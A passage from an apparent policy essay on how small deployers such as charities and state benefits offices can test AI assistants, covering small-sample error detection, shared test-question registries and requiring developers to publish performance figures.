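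The objection is stronger for a charity with two employees and 50 questions a week, but the charity can still run a test of 30 questions in an afternoon. If the assistant makes serious errors in 10% of its answers, the charity has a 96% chance of seeing at least one. A small test is therefore a quick way to reject a bad product, but it can't establish that a product is good, because the error rate could still be almost 10% even if all 30 answers are correct. The charity should have someone check every answer before sending it, which at two minutes each would take less than two hours a week.

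Small deployers can also share the work of testing. Benefits offices in the same state follow many of the same rules, so they could write one set of test questions and publish the results for each product and version. The GovAI Coalition already has a registry of fact sheets where such results could go. The offices should keep some of the questions private to keep them out of models' training data. Each office would still have to test its local rules and settings.

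A procedure for deployers can also give developers an excuse to do less, as several people told Kawakami and colleagues they feared. It would be wasteful for hundreds of offices to measure separately how well the same model understands Somali when the developer could do it once and publish the result. A single charity can't insist on that, but a state government buying for all its counties could refuse to sign a contract until the developer supplies the figures.
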